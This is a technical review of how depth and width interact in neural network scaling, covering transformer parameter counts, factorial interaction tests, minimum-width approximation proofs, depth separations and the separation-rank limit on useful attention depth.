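# Depth and width in neural network scaling: when extra layers need extra width

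## Depth, width, and what it means for one to depend on the other

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, or parameters, which training tunes on examples. The computation runs in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by matrices of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes a new vector to the next layer. Depth, ℓ, is the number of layers an input passes through. Width, m, is the length of the vector passed between layers. An engineer with more computing power can increase either, and researchers have long disagreed about how much the value of extra layers depends on width.

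The question matters most for transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of length m. It revises these vectors layer by layer, then uses them to assign a probability to every possible next token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Inside the feed-forward network, the vector temporarily grows, usually to length 4m. The length m between layers is called the residual width, and the longer length inside the feed-forward network is called the hidden width. "Width" on its own means the residual width.

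### Residual connections, normalisation and loss

In most deep networks a block of layers computes a correction and adds it to its own input. This link from input to output is a residual connection. In the standard transformer layout, known as Pre-LN, each part of a layer performs the update that Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, write as

h_k = h_{k−1} + F_k(LN(h_{k−1}))

Here h_k is the vector after step k, F_k is the attention or feed-forward computation, and LN is a normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. The normalisation applies only to the copy that enters the block, so the running sum stays unnormalised.

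If F_k outputs zero, the vector passes through unchanged, so inserting such a block into a trained network doesn't change the function it computes. In principle, a deeper residual network can therefore always match a shallower one of the same width. When added layers make a network worse, the cause must be the training procedure or the limits of the data, because the deeper network can still represent the better function.

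Whether extra layers make a network worse can depend on which loss is measured. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks*, distinguish the training loss, the average error on the examples used in training, from the test loss, the average error on a separate sample. Both estimate the risk, the expected error over the whole distribution that the examples come from, but the training loss is usually too low. Enlarging a network can lower the training loss (an optimisation gain) but also widen the gap between training and test loss (a statistical penalty). Extra layers improve performance on new data only if the training loss falls by more than the gap widens.

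The usual loss for language models is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the loss falls by 0.1 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens rises by about 10 per cent.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many trained models, that relates this loss to model size, the amount of data or the amount of computation used. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of the parameter count N, with an exponent of about 0.076, when data and computation are plentiful. Doubling N then multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Their law has no separate term for depth or width, which affect the predicted loss only through N.

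### Counting the parameters of a transformer

Nearly every argument about depth and width relies on the number of weights in a transformer layer. *Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) counts them in three steps, and Kaplan and colleagues get the same total.

Attention starts by computing three new vectors for each token, known as its query, key and value. Each needs a matrix with m rows and m columns, once the separate attention "heads" are put side by side, which makes 3m² weights. One more m-by-m matrix then maps the result of attention back into the running sum, for another m². The feed-forward network has a matrix that expands the vector from m numbers to 4m and another that shrinks it back, and each of these holds 4m² weights. The sum is 3m² + m² + 8m² = 12m² per layer, or

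N ≈ 12ℓm²

for the whole stack. The count leaves out small items such as biases and normalisation weights. As a check, Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, give GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, as 96 layers of width 12,288. The formula yields 174 billion.

It also leaves out the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, which make up a large share of a small model's weights. A network of 24 layers and width 1,024 in Wang and colleagues' benchmark has 302 million weights in its layers and 405 million in total. "The same size" can therefore mean the same number of weights in the layers or the same total. Embeddings grow with width but not with depth, so if two networks have the same total, the narrower one has more weights in its layers.

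Because the formula squares the width, doubling the width quadruples N, while doubling the depth only doubles it. An extra layer adds 3.1 million weights at width 512 and 12.6 million at width 1,024.

### Three claims that go by the same name

Cheng and colleagues use "depth–width coupling" for the idea that the benefit of more depth depends on whether width grows enough to support it. But the statement that deep networks need to be wide can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

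Depth and width interact when an added layer lowers the loss by more in a wide network than in a narrow one. Testing this takes four networks, one for each combination of depth (shallow or deep) and width (narrow or wide). The losses below are invented.

| | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 3.60 | 3.30 |
| 24 layers | 3.50 | 3.10 |
| Gain from 12 more layers | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The interaction is the difference between the two gains, 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. If it were zero, extra depth would help equally at both widths, and if it were negative, depth would help more in the narrow network. Medical statisticians calculate the interaction between two treatments in the same way. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines it as the response rate with both treatments, minus the rates for each treatment alone, plus the rate with neither.

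The test treats depth and width symmetrically. In the same table, widening the network gains 0.30 at 12 layers and 0.40 at 24, and the difference is again 0.10. A positive interaction therefore supports "width needs depth" as much as "depth needs width". The test also doesn't adjust for the number of weights added. The 12 extra layers add about 38 million weights in the narrow network and 151 million in the wide one, so in this example it takes four times as many added weights to double the gain. Wang and colleagues object to growing depth at fixed width for a related reason, which is that it mixes the effect of depth with the effect of model size.

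Whether the effect of depth depends on width can also depend on the scale used to measure the loss. Under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the depth cuts the loss by about 5.1 per cent at any width, so there is no interaction on a percentage scale. In nats there is a small negative one. If a narrow network starts at 3.60 and one twice as wide starts at 3.24, doubling the depth lowers their losses by 0.18 and 0.17. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a psychology paper, points out that a suitable rescaling can remove any interaction in which the plotted lines do not cross. According to the genetics paper *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a change of sign remains under every rescaling. For neural networks, that would mean that added layers lower the loss in a wide network and raise it in a narrow one.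 For milder cases the sensible scale is the loss in nats, since researchers state most of the competing formulas on it, but a small interaction on that scale deserves little weight.

When the parameter count N is fixed, a deeper network must be narrower. Rearranging the parameter formula gives a width of m = √(N/(12ℓ)), so a network with four times the depth ℓ has half the width. Among the networks of about 400 million parameters that Wang and colleagues trained, the shallowest has 16 layers of width 1,216 and the deepest has 70 layers of width 640. It is still an open question where the best compromise lies and how much worse other networks perform.

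Depth may depend on width through a **threshold**, a width below which added layers bring no gain. In a stronger version, they do harm. Fahim and Karim propose that each width m has a critical depth, which grows roughly as m^0.44, and that layers beyond it raise the loss. If there is a threshold, depth and width interact across it, because added layers help a network above the threshold but not one below it. Depth and width can also interact without a threshold, since the gain from a layer could grow smoothly with width and never be zero.

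### A trade-off without an interaction

It is tempting to reason that if the best network of a given size is neither very deep nor very wide, then depth and width must depend on each other. A simple formula shows why this is wrong. Suppose that

loss = a/m + b/ℓ + c

where a, b and c are positive constants. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted a formula close to this one, with an extra term for data, to published losses of language models. They read the width term as error from having too little room to represent information, and the depth term as error from transforming it imperfectly. The constant c is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable.

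Under this formula, going from ℓ layers to ℓ + 1 lowers the loss by b/ℓ − b/(ℓ + 1) = b/(ℓ(ℓ + 1)). This expression does not include width, so adding a layer lowers the loss by the same amount in a narrow network as in a wide one, and the interaction in every two-by-two table is zero.

Now fix the budget. With invented constants a = 512, b = 4 and c = 2, these three networks all have about 201 million parameters:

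| Layers | Width | Width term | Depth term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,048 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 64 | 512 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 3.06 |

The middle shape has the lowest loss. Going from 16 layers to 64 still lowers the loss by 0.19, as it would at any width, but the narrowing needed to keep N fixed raises it by 0.50. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) derives the best aspect ratio m/ℓ at fixed N, which is a/(2b), or 64 with these constants. Because this ratio is the same at every N, a network twice as wide should also be twice as deep. Neither depth nor width needs the other in this formula, but someone who looked only at well-designed networks of different sizes would see them rise together and might conclude that each does.

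Real losses may well contain an interaction too. Liu and colleagues allow for cross terms that involve both depth and width, and attribute them to the interplay between imperfect representation and imperfect transformation. They expect these terms to be small when depth and width are both large, and drop them before fitting. This is a reasonable approximation, but because the fitted formula has no cross terms, a good fit is only indirect evidence that the interaction is small.

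### Which experiment tests which claim

Testing for an interaction requires a grid of several depths, each trained at several widths. A sweep at fixed N cannot replace it. Since m = √(N/12ℓ), no two networks in such a sweep share a width or a depth, so the sweep cannot fill even one column of the two-by-two table. It directly shows which combination of depth and width works best for a given budget, but not whether the effect of one depends on the other.

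Sweeps at several budgets do better because together they cover a two-dimensional range of depths and widths. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 152 shapes at twelve budgets between 0.3 million and 50 million parameters. They compared formulas by how well each predicted the losses at a budget left out of the fit. A formula with separable depth and width terms had a typical error of 0.072, compared with 0.070 for one in which the preferred depth shifts with the budget. These errors are too close to clearly favor either formula. The larger models were also trained on more data, so differences between budgets don't reflect shape alone.

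A grid has weaknesses too, as Fahim and Karim's shows. Going from 8 layers to 16 lowers their loss by 0.110 at width 256, 0.108 at 512, 0.278 at 1,024 and 0.051 at 1,536. The interaction is therefore strongly positive between widths 512 and 1,024 but strongly negative between 1,024 and 1,536. No sensible theory predicts this pattern, and the likelier explanation is noise or uneven tuning, because they trained each shape once and used a single peak learning rate (the size of the training steps) throughout. Using the same random seed for every run does not give the networks a shared starting point, because different shapes have different sets of weights to initialise. Shape is therefore not the only source of difference, contrary to what Fahim and Karim argue. An interaction is a difference between differences, so it is affected by the errors of all four runs. Measuring it reliably takes repeated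 runs and a learning rate tuned for each shape, or at least a check that one rate suits them all.

Testing the threshold claim requires longer curves, with many depths at each of several widths, to find where each curve flattens. Flatness at one width proves little. With the invented constants above, the 65th layer lowers the loss by less than 0.001 at every width, a change few experiments could detect. Stronger evidence would be a flattening point that moves to greater depths as the network gets wider, since in the additive formula it stays at the same depth.

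### What each kind of evidence can show

Proofs about representation compare the best functions that two kinds of network could compute with any choice of weights. They can establish a threshold width below which no choice of weights lets a network do a task. They do not involve training or data, so they cannot show whether training would find the better function or whether ordinary text contains such tasks.

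Theories of training and generalisation account for the learning procedure or the finite sample, but they rely on simplifying assumptions such as unlimited width or bounded weights. Many of their results give upper bounds on the statistical penalty of using a larger network. For instance, Cheng and colleagues prove that an added block lowers the test loss when the gains exceed such a bound. If the gains fall short of the bound, the block may still help, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it does.

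Controlled experiments measure real losses, but only for one architecture and one training recipe at a time. Wang and colleagues found that making networks deeper and narrower at fixed size raised the loss with standard Pre-LN residual connections but lowered it with two newer designs. An effect attributed to depth in one architecture may therefore be due to its residual connections.

Fitting a loss formula to hundreds of training runs averages out some of the noise, but the fit can only detect effects that the formula can represent. An additive formula, for example, has no term for an interaction between width and depth. The choice of models also limits what a fit can show. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gemstones* that most earlier model families lie close to a single line in the plane of widths and depths. If width m equals kℓ throughout a family, where ℓ is depth,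 then a/m + b/ℓ becomes (a/k + b)/ℓ, and no amount of data from that family can separate the effect of width from that of depth. Liu and Gore encountered this problem with the Farseer family, whose widths are exactly proportional to its depths. Even when model shapes vary, fits can be sensitive to the choice of data. When McLeish and colleagues restricted one of their fits to later stages of training, the exponent linking the best model size to the computing budget rose from 0.46 to 0.80.

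## Proofs about what narrow and deep networks can represent

Most proofs about representation concern plain feed-forward networks, which have no attention or residual connections. Their nonlinear function is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In these networks, the residual width and the hidden width are the same, and m is the number of units (vector entries) in the widest layer.

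Since the late 1980s mathematicians have known that a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, if it is wide enough. Around 2017 several groups asked whether narrow layers can do the same if there are enough of them. They can, but only above a minimum width.

### The minimum width

A ReLU network of width 1 cannot represent the V-shaped function |2x − 1|, which falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. Each layer multiplies a single number by a weight, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. These steps can only preserve or reverse the order of their inputs, so the output cannot rise in one place and fall in another. However many layers the network has, it can do no better than output ½ everywhere, with a maximum error of ½. A network of width 2 computes the function exactly with one hidden layer, as ReLU(2x −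 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x).

With two inputs, width 1 fails because the first layer keeps only one weighted sum of them. Width 2 can keep both inputs but still fails. *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width* (Hanin and Sellke, 2017) proves this with the bowl-shaped function (x₁ − ½)² + (x₂ − ½)², whose contour lines are circles. The network is linear on the convex region where no unit clips to zero. Any input outside that region belongs to a set of inputs that share an output and stretch to infinity. A closed contour can therefore lie only in the linear region, but a linear function cannot form a bowl. Width 3 is enough, because two units can carry the inputs along unchanged while the third builds up the output.

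The same argument gives a minimum of d_in + 1 for d_in inputs and one output. For average error over unbounded inputs, *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) placed the minimum between d_in + 1 and d_in + 4. *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2020) found the exact value, including for several outputs. Its network packs the inputs into the digits of one number, converts that number into a code for the output and unpacks the code, so it never needs to hold inputs and outputs side by side. *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* (Kim, Min and Park, 2023) showed that a slightly smaller width can be enough when the inputs are bounded.

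| Error to be made small | Inputs | Minimum width | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error, one output | Bounded | d_in + 1 | Hanin and Sellke |
| Largest error, d_out outputs | Bounded | Between d_in + 1 and d_in + d_out | Hanin and Sellke |
| Average error | Unbounded | The larger of d_in + 1 and d_out | Park and colleagues |
| Average error | Bounded | The largest of d_in, d_out and 2 | Kim and colleagues |

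The minimum width in the second row is still unknown in general. For a ReLU network with 10 inputs and 10 outputs, the best bounds listed in *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (Yang, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) place it between 11 and 20.

Networks close to the minimum width can need to be very deep. In Hanin and Sellke's construction, the number of layers grows as (1/δ)^(d_in + 1), where δ is the distance over which the target function changes by no more than the permitted error. With 10 inputs, halving δ multiplies the depth by about 2,000.

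In a residual network, the hidden layer inside each block can be narrower than the vector passed between blocks. *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* (2018) proves that blocks with a single hidden unit suffice to approximate a function with one output, because the residual connection carries the inputs past each block. Zhou, Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Minimum Block Width for Universal Approximation by Residual Neural Networks*, prove that the length of the vector between blocks must be at least the larger of d_in and d_out, whatever the hidden width.

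Part of this limit applies directly to language models. If the last step is a linear map from m numbers to d_out scores and m is smaller than d_out, many combinations of scores are impossible. GPT-3 computes scores for about 50,000 possible tokens from a vector of 12,288 numbers, so it is far too narrow to represent every function from text to scores. It still predicts text well. The limit can matter very little if the functions a network cannot represent are unlike the one needed to predict text.

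### Functions that need depth

Above the minimum width, extra depth can make up for missing width, sometimes at a huge saving. The standard example is a sawtooth function from the computer scientist Matus Telgarsky's *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015). It starts from a tent, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Three ReLU units compute it:

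T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½) + 2 ReLU(x − 1)

Applying T to its own output gives two tents side by side, because the inner tent runs through the whole interval twice. A third application gives four tents, and L applications give a sawtooth with 2^L straight pieces. A network with L layers of width 3 can therefore compute this sawtooth.

Counting linear pieces shows why a shallow network can need far more width than a deep one to represent the same function. Adding two piecewise linear functions with a and b pieces gives at most a + b pieces, while composing them can give ab. A ReLU has two pieces, so a network with ℓ layers of width m produces at most (2m)^ℓ. Sixty layers of width 3 can produce a sawtooth with 2^60 pieces, so matching it requires a width of at least 32 with 10 layers, 512 with 6 layers, and 524,288 with 3 layers.

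The sawtooth is also hard to approximate, because a long straight piece passes through many teeth and misses part of each one. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for every large enough L there is a function that a network with on the order of L² layers and L² units computes exactly, but every network with at most L layers and 2^L units has an average error of at least 1/32 on it.

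The sawtooth is an extreme function, however. With 60 applications of T, moving the input by 2^−60 can change the output from 0 to 1, and standard double-precision arithmetic cannot represent so small a change near x = 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) proves that depth brings little or no benefit here if we measure a network's size by a norm of its weights instead of its number of units. The norm needed for the sawtooth grows exponentially with L at every depth.

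*Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) extended exponential gaps in required width to every pair of adjacent fixed depths, k and k + 1, where k is at least 2 and counts the output layer. For d_in inputs, the deeper network needs a width on the order of d_in⁴. The shallower one has a squared error of at least 1/24 unless its width exceeds 2^d_in / (2d_in(k − 1)). The construction uses inputs exponentially far from the origin, and rescaling them to a normal range would make the function exponentially steep.

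Exponential gaps do not always require steep functions. Safran cites one between depths 2 and 3 for a function of bounded slope on a ball, although the result assumes a limit on the size of the shallow network's weights. Such gaps also depend heavily on the distribution of inputs. When inputs are spread evenly over a cube, a single hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate any function of bounded slope to a fixed accuracy. A depth separation for one function and one distribution is therefore weak evidence about ordinary data.

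### Imitating a wide network with a deep one

Pu and colleagues asked whether some wide, shallow networks are equally hard for narrow ones to match. They proved that the depth a narrow network needs can grow at least polynomially with the width of the wide one. For every large enough k, there is a 3-layer network of width 2k² that no network of width k^1.5 and depth k + 2 with bounded weights can match. They then trained narrower networks to copy wide ones with random weights, and reached average squared errors between 0.0003 and 0.008. This was a mild test, since the targets had only one or two inputs, and the widest had width 50 while the network trained to copy it had width 34.

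Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that replacing a wide ReLU network with a narrow, deep one never requires exponentially more weights. For any ReLU network of width m and depth ℓ, some network of width 5d_in (or 10, if that is larger) approximates it as closely as desired on all but a small fraction of inputs. The number of weights rises from about m²ℓ to about m²ℓ², apart from logarithmic factors.

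The narrow network computes the wide network's units one at a time. It first packs all the numbers in a layer into the digits of a single number. To imitate one unit, it extracts those numbers one by one, using a sawtooth function to read their binary digits. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the result to a running total. It then stores the unit's output in the digits of another number and moves on to the next unit.

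This reduces the width and only modestly increases the number of weights, but it requires far more layers. For an original network with 10 layers of width 1,000, the narrow network needs on the order of m²ℓ², or 100 million, layers before logarithmic factors. Some of its weights are also exponentially large in m and ℓ. Keeping every weight below 2 multiplies the number of weights by roughly another factor of mℓ. Vardi and colleagues leave open which of the two networks would be easier to train.

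In principle, depth is therefore the stronger resource, because replacing width with depth increases a network's size by at most a polynomial factor, while replacing depth with width can increase it exponentially. But a network that needs 100 million sequential steps is not a practical substitute for one that needs ten.

### Graph problems for transformers

In a transformer, attention layers act as rounds of communication between tokens, and width limits how much information each token's vector can hold between rounds. Massively Parallel Computation is a similar model in which many machines with limited memory exchange messages in rounds. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a constant number of attention layers can simulate a constant number of these rounds, and vice versa.

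For example, suppose a transformer must decide whether a graph of n nodes is connected. If each vector can hold only a little information, the information has to spread in stages. Each round can double the distance it covers, so about log₂ n rounds are enough, or 10 for a graph of 1,000 nodes. In *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) proved that logarithmic depth is sufficient for connectivity. They also proved that it is necessary at widths well below n, assuming the conjecture that parallel algorithms with so little memory per machine need a logarithmic number of rounds to tell one cycle of n nodes from two cycles of n/2.

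*Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) instead holds depth constant and lets width grow with the size of the graph. Each token represents one node and starts with a list of n zeros and ones marking its neighbours.

| Task | Width at constant depth |
|---|---|
| Tell one cycle from two | Order n suffices, with two attention layers |
| Decide whether a graph is connected | Order n, times powers of log n, suffices |
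| Find two nodes with edges in both directions | Order n suffices, and nearly that much is necessary |
| Count copies of a pattern with k nodes | Order n^(2 − 1/k) suffices |
| Verify a cycle that uses every edge once | Nearly n² is necessary, given the conjecture |

The first task is easy at this width because the graph has only n edges, so attention can gather them all into one token, and that token's feed-forward network can then solve the problem. By the same method, a width of order n² is enough for any graph problem. The lower bound for the third task does not depend on a conjecture. For networks with residual connections, the product of width, depth, number of attention heads and bits of precision must be at least proportional to n, so doubling the depth halves the width the bound requires.

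These results assume that a feed-forward network can compute any function of a token's vector, so "constant depth" counts only the attention layers. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that, without this assumption, constant-depth transformers of any polynomial width can compute only what constant-depth threshold circuits can. Extra width only gives them more space to store intermediate values. Complexity theorists do not expect such circuits to decide connectivity, so in the graph results, part of the computational power that seems to come from width comes from the unlimited feed-forward networks.

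Yehudai and colleagues also trained standard transformers of about 100,000 parameters, in five shapes from 1 layer of width 125 to 10 layers of width 40. All five shapes reached similar losses and accuracy on connectivity, triangle counting and 4-cycle counting in graphs of 50 and 100 nodes, but the shallow ones ran much faster. This supports choosing wide, shallow models for speed on such tasks, but it is weak evidence for the theorems, because a task on which every shape does equally well cannot reveal a threshold.

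In their second experiment, they trained one-layer transformers to count 4-cycles in graphs of 50 to 400 nodes and recorded the width at which the model failed to fit the data. This critical width grew roughly in proportion to the number of nodes. Since all the models had one layer, the experiment does not show whether more layers would lower the critical width.

### Composing functions step by step

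For some tasks, making up for one missing layer takes a very large increase in width. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) studies prompts that describe a chain of ℓ functions. The model must apply the first function, feed the result into the second, and so on. In a decoder-only transformer, the design of most language models, a token can draw information only from earlier tokens. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order, so the tokens that describe the second function have no access to the result of the first. The tokens at the end of the prompt have to collect the results one after another, roughly one per layer.

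Chen and colleagues proved that ℓ + 1 layers can do this with a width that grows only as a power of log n, where n is the length of the prompt. With only ℓ layers, the product of total head width (usually equal to m) and bits of precision must exceed n^(2^(−4ℓ)). Unlike earlier results for several layers, this bound does not rely on any unproved conjecture.

The exponent shrinks so fast that the bound is too weak to matter at realistic sizes. For a prompt of a million tokens, it requires the product to exceed about 2.4 with one layer and 1.06 with two. It would rule out a two-layer transformer of width 1,024 with 16-bit numbers only if the prompt had more than 2^3,584 tokens. The theorem establishes a difference in growth rates, and real transformers may need far more width than it requires. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves a stronger bound for state-space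 models, an alternative to transformers that processes text using a running memory. With too few layers, the square of the memory's width times its precision must grow in proportion to the size of the functions' domain.

Models can also avoid the limit by writing out intermediate results. Chen and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer can solve the task with a small width if it generates one result at a time, which takes more steps but replaces depth.

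### Positive and negative interactions

In the two-by-two comparison of shallow and deep, narrow and wide networks, these proofs support interactions of both signs. The interaction can be positive near the minimum width. Above that width, enough layers make the error as small as desired, but below it, some functions can't be approximated without an error that no number of layers can remove. This doesn't mean that extra layers are useless below the minimum width, since they may still reduce the error until only that irremovable part is left.

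For function composition, by contrast, extra depth helps a narrow transformer more than a wide one. One more layer takes a narrow transformer from failure to success, but a wide enough transformer already succeeds without it. The same is true of connectivity if the feed-forward networks are assumed to be unlimited. For smooth functions, *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) shows that a transformer can trade depth for width at the same guaranteed accuracy, as long as the product of the two stays the same, the width is at least four times the token dimension, and the depth is at least 6 blocks.

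Each theorem is about a particular function or the hardest function in a class, so we can't tell from any of them which sign applies to ordinary text. Training may also never find a network that stores a thousand numbers in the digits of one. One line of work on self-attention derives a more specific limit from separation rank, which measures how strongly a function ties together two parts of its input. The limit is a depth, growing with the logarithm of width, beyond which extra layers lose their special advantage.

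## A width-dependent limit on useful depth in self-attention

The claim that a transformer of a given width can make good use of only so many attention layers goes back to *Limits to Depth Efficiencies of Self-Attention*, by Levine, Sharir and colleagues (2020). They wanted to explain why extra layers had greatly improved convolutional networks, the standard design for images, while Kaplan and colleagues had found that a transformer's loss depends strongly on its size and only weakly on its shape. They argued that stacking attention layers is so effective that the first few layers exhaust what a vector of length m can support, rather than the more obvious explanation that stacking achieves little.

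They support their case with a proof about a simplified transformer and with training runs on real ones. Both give a limit that grows with the logarithm of width, but the two limits fall at very different depths.

### Separation rank

The proof measures how strongly a function ties together two parts of its input. Split a text into two halves, A and B. The separation rank of a function y is the smallest number R for which

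y(A, B) = g₁(A)h₁(B) + g₂(A)h₂(B) + … + g_R(A)h_R(B)

where each g depends only on the first half and each h only on the second. With one number in each half, (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) has rank 1, because it is already a single product. The sum x₁ + x₂ has rank 2, and (x₁ + x₂)², which expands to x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂², has rank 3.

For an example closer to language, suppose that each half of a text contains one of k names, and that y is 1 if the two names match and 0 if they differ. This function has rank k because it is a sum of k products, one for each name (for example, "Anna is in the first half" times "Anna is in the second half"), and no shorter sum equals it. A function of rank 1 cannot check for a match. If a rank-1 function were a probability density, the two halves would be statistically independent.

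In the simplified transformer, every split of the text into equal halves gives the same rank. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring positions first, so they reach high ranks for a split into odd and even positions but only low ranks for a split down the middle. Levine and colleagues see this difference as a reason attention suits language, where a word can depend on a distant one.

### The simplified network

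In an ordinary attention layer, each token compares its query with the keys of the other tokens. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer adds up the tokens' values using those weights. Levine and colleagues remove the softmax, the ReLU in the feed-forward network and the normalisation. Without its ReLU, the feed-forward network is only a matrix, and they merge it with the attention matrices. One layer then computes

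y_i = Σ_j Σ_h ⟨Q_h x_i, K_h x_j⟩ O_h V_h x_j

Here x_i is the vector of token i, and the sums run over all tokens j and all H attention heads h. Q, K, V and O are weight matrices, and angle brackets mean the dot product.

Each term in this sum multiplies three vectors from the layer below: x_i once, and x_j twice, as key and as value. In the second layer, each of those vectors is a sum of threefold products, so each term has nine factors. After ℓ layers, each term has 3^ℓ factors, or 729 after six layers. The number of token positions other than i that a single term draws on grows at nearly the same rate. It is 1, 4, 13 and 40 after the first four layers, and 364 after six.

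Levine and colleagues defend the simplification by citing experiments by other groups. One group built a transformer that performs all its attention steps before its feed-forward steps. Its loss was about 0.01 nats higher than that of the usual arrangement, which is within the noise. Another group found that attention without softmax did as well as standard attention on almost all the artificial tasks they tested. The first result suggests that attention layers can mix tokens well without ReLUs in between, but it doesn't show that a language model can do without ReLUs, because that transformer still had them at the end.

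### Why width caps the benefit of depth

The limit arises because every output of the simplified network is a sum of products with 3^ℓ factors, and its rank depends on how many different products are possible. The number of products of D factors that can be formed from m quantities, ignoring order, grows roughly as m^D when D is much smaller than m, because each extra factor multiplies the number of possibilities by up to m. When D is much larger than m, it grows roughly as D^m, because two products can differ only in how often each of the m quantities appears.

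Replacing D by 3^ℓ gives about m^(3^ℓ) while the network is shallow and about 3^(ℓm) once it is deep. The change happens when 3^ℓ is close to m, at a depth of about log₃(m). The two theorems make this precise for networks with more than one attention head and hold for almost every choice of weights.

**Below the threshold**, where ℓ < log₃(m):

3^(ℓ−2) × (log₃(m − H) + 2 − log₃2 − ℓ) ≤ log₃(rank) ≤ ½(3^ℓ − 1) × log₃(m + H)

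**Above the threshold**, where ℓ > log₃(m):

½mℓ − (corrections) ≤ log₃(rank) ≤ 2mℓ − (corrections)

The corrections are of order ℓ and m log m. Below the threshold, the rank grows double-exponentially with depth but only as a power of width. Above it, the leading term in the logarithm of the rank is mℓ, so doubling the depth raises this term as much as doubling the width.

The threshold changes little across the widths people use. Tripling the width raises it by one layer, from 6.3 layers at width 1,000 to 7.3 at width 3,000. Below the threshold, a shallower network needs far more width to match a deeper one. Levine and colleagues calculate that exactly matching a six-layer network of width 1,000 would require a width of about 200,000 with three layers and about 2 × 10¹⁷ with two. The three-layer network would have 1.4 trillion parameters, compared with 72 million for the six-layer one.

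Above the threshold, depth and width contribute equally to the leading term, mℓ, but doubling the width takes more parameters than doubling the depth. At a fixed budget of N parameters, mℓ equals √(Nℓ/12), which still rises with depth. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about four, so the theorem can't be used to rank two networks of equal size unless one is many times deeper than the other. It also gives no reason to expect the deeper network to be worse.

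A follow-up paper, *Which transformer architecture fits my data?* (2021), adds a second limit, set by the rank r of the embedding table, which can't exceed the vocabulary size. If r is below m, it replaces m in the upper bound. Widening the network further then doesn't raise the bound, and deepening it is again the better use of parameters, even above log₃(m) layers.

### Objections to the proof

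NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2020 and published its referees' reports, which contain several good objections. One referee pointed out that "almost every" choice of weights may not include the ones that matter, since training tends to lead networks into a small, special subset of all possible weights. Another noted that the upper bounds seem to cross somewhat below log₃(m), so the threshold's exact position is uncertain. The same referee objected that a residual connection can't merge with the attention matrices, because it adds a single vector to a product of three. Levine and colleagues answer this objection in an appendix by proving that residual connections raise the upper bounds only slightly.

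An early draft of the paper used the threshold to recommend minimum depths, from 5 layers at 10 million parameters to 9 layers at 100 billion. The strongest objection came from a referee who followed this advice to reshape BERT-large, Google's 24-layer language model, into a shallower and wider network with the same number of parameters. The reshaped network performed much worse. The referee gave no figures and suspected that optimisation was partly responsible, but the result shows that a network well above log₃(m) layers can still perform much worse after losing some of them.

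One weakness of separation rank as a measure of what a language model can do is that it counts terms regardless of their size. For example, x₁ has rank 1 and x₁ + 0.000001x₂ has rank 2, though the two functions are interchangeable for most purposes. So even if a proof based on separation rank shows that a shallow network cannot match a deep one exactly, the shallow network might still approximate it closely.

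The theorems also treat each token's vector as continuous, but real text is drawn from a finite set of tokens. Levine and colleagues trained on sequences of 128 tokens. Even with a vocabulary of 50,000, half of such a sequence can take only about 3^630 forms, and no function of these sequences can have a higher rank. For a 24-layer network of width 572 with two heads, the second theorem gives a rank of at least 3^4,700. The cap on rank for a network of this size is so far above the highest rank possible on this text that it can hardly be what limits the network.

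### Crossing points in real transformers

In the conference version of the paper, Levine and colleagues trained standard decoder-only transformers, which include everything the proof leaves out, with 6, 12 and 24 layers on English Wikipedia. Small networks of different depths but equal size did about equally well. As they widened the networks, the deeper ones began to do better than shallower ones of the same size. The 24-layer networks overtook the 12-layer ones at a larger size than the one at which 12 layers overtook 6.

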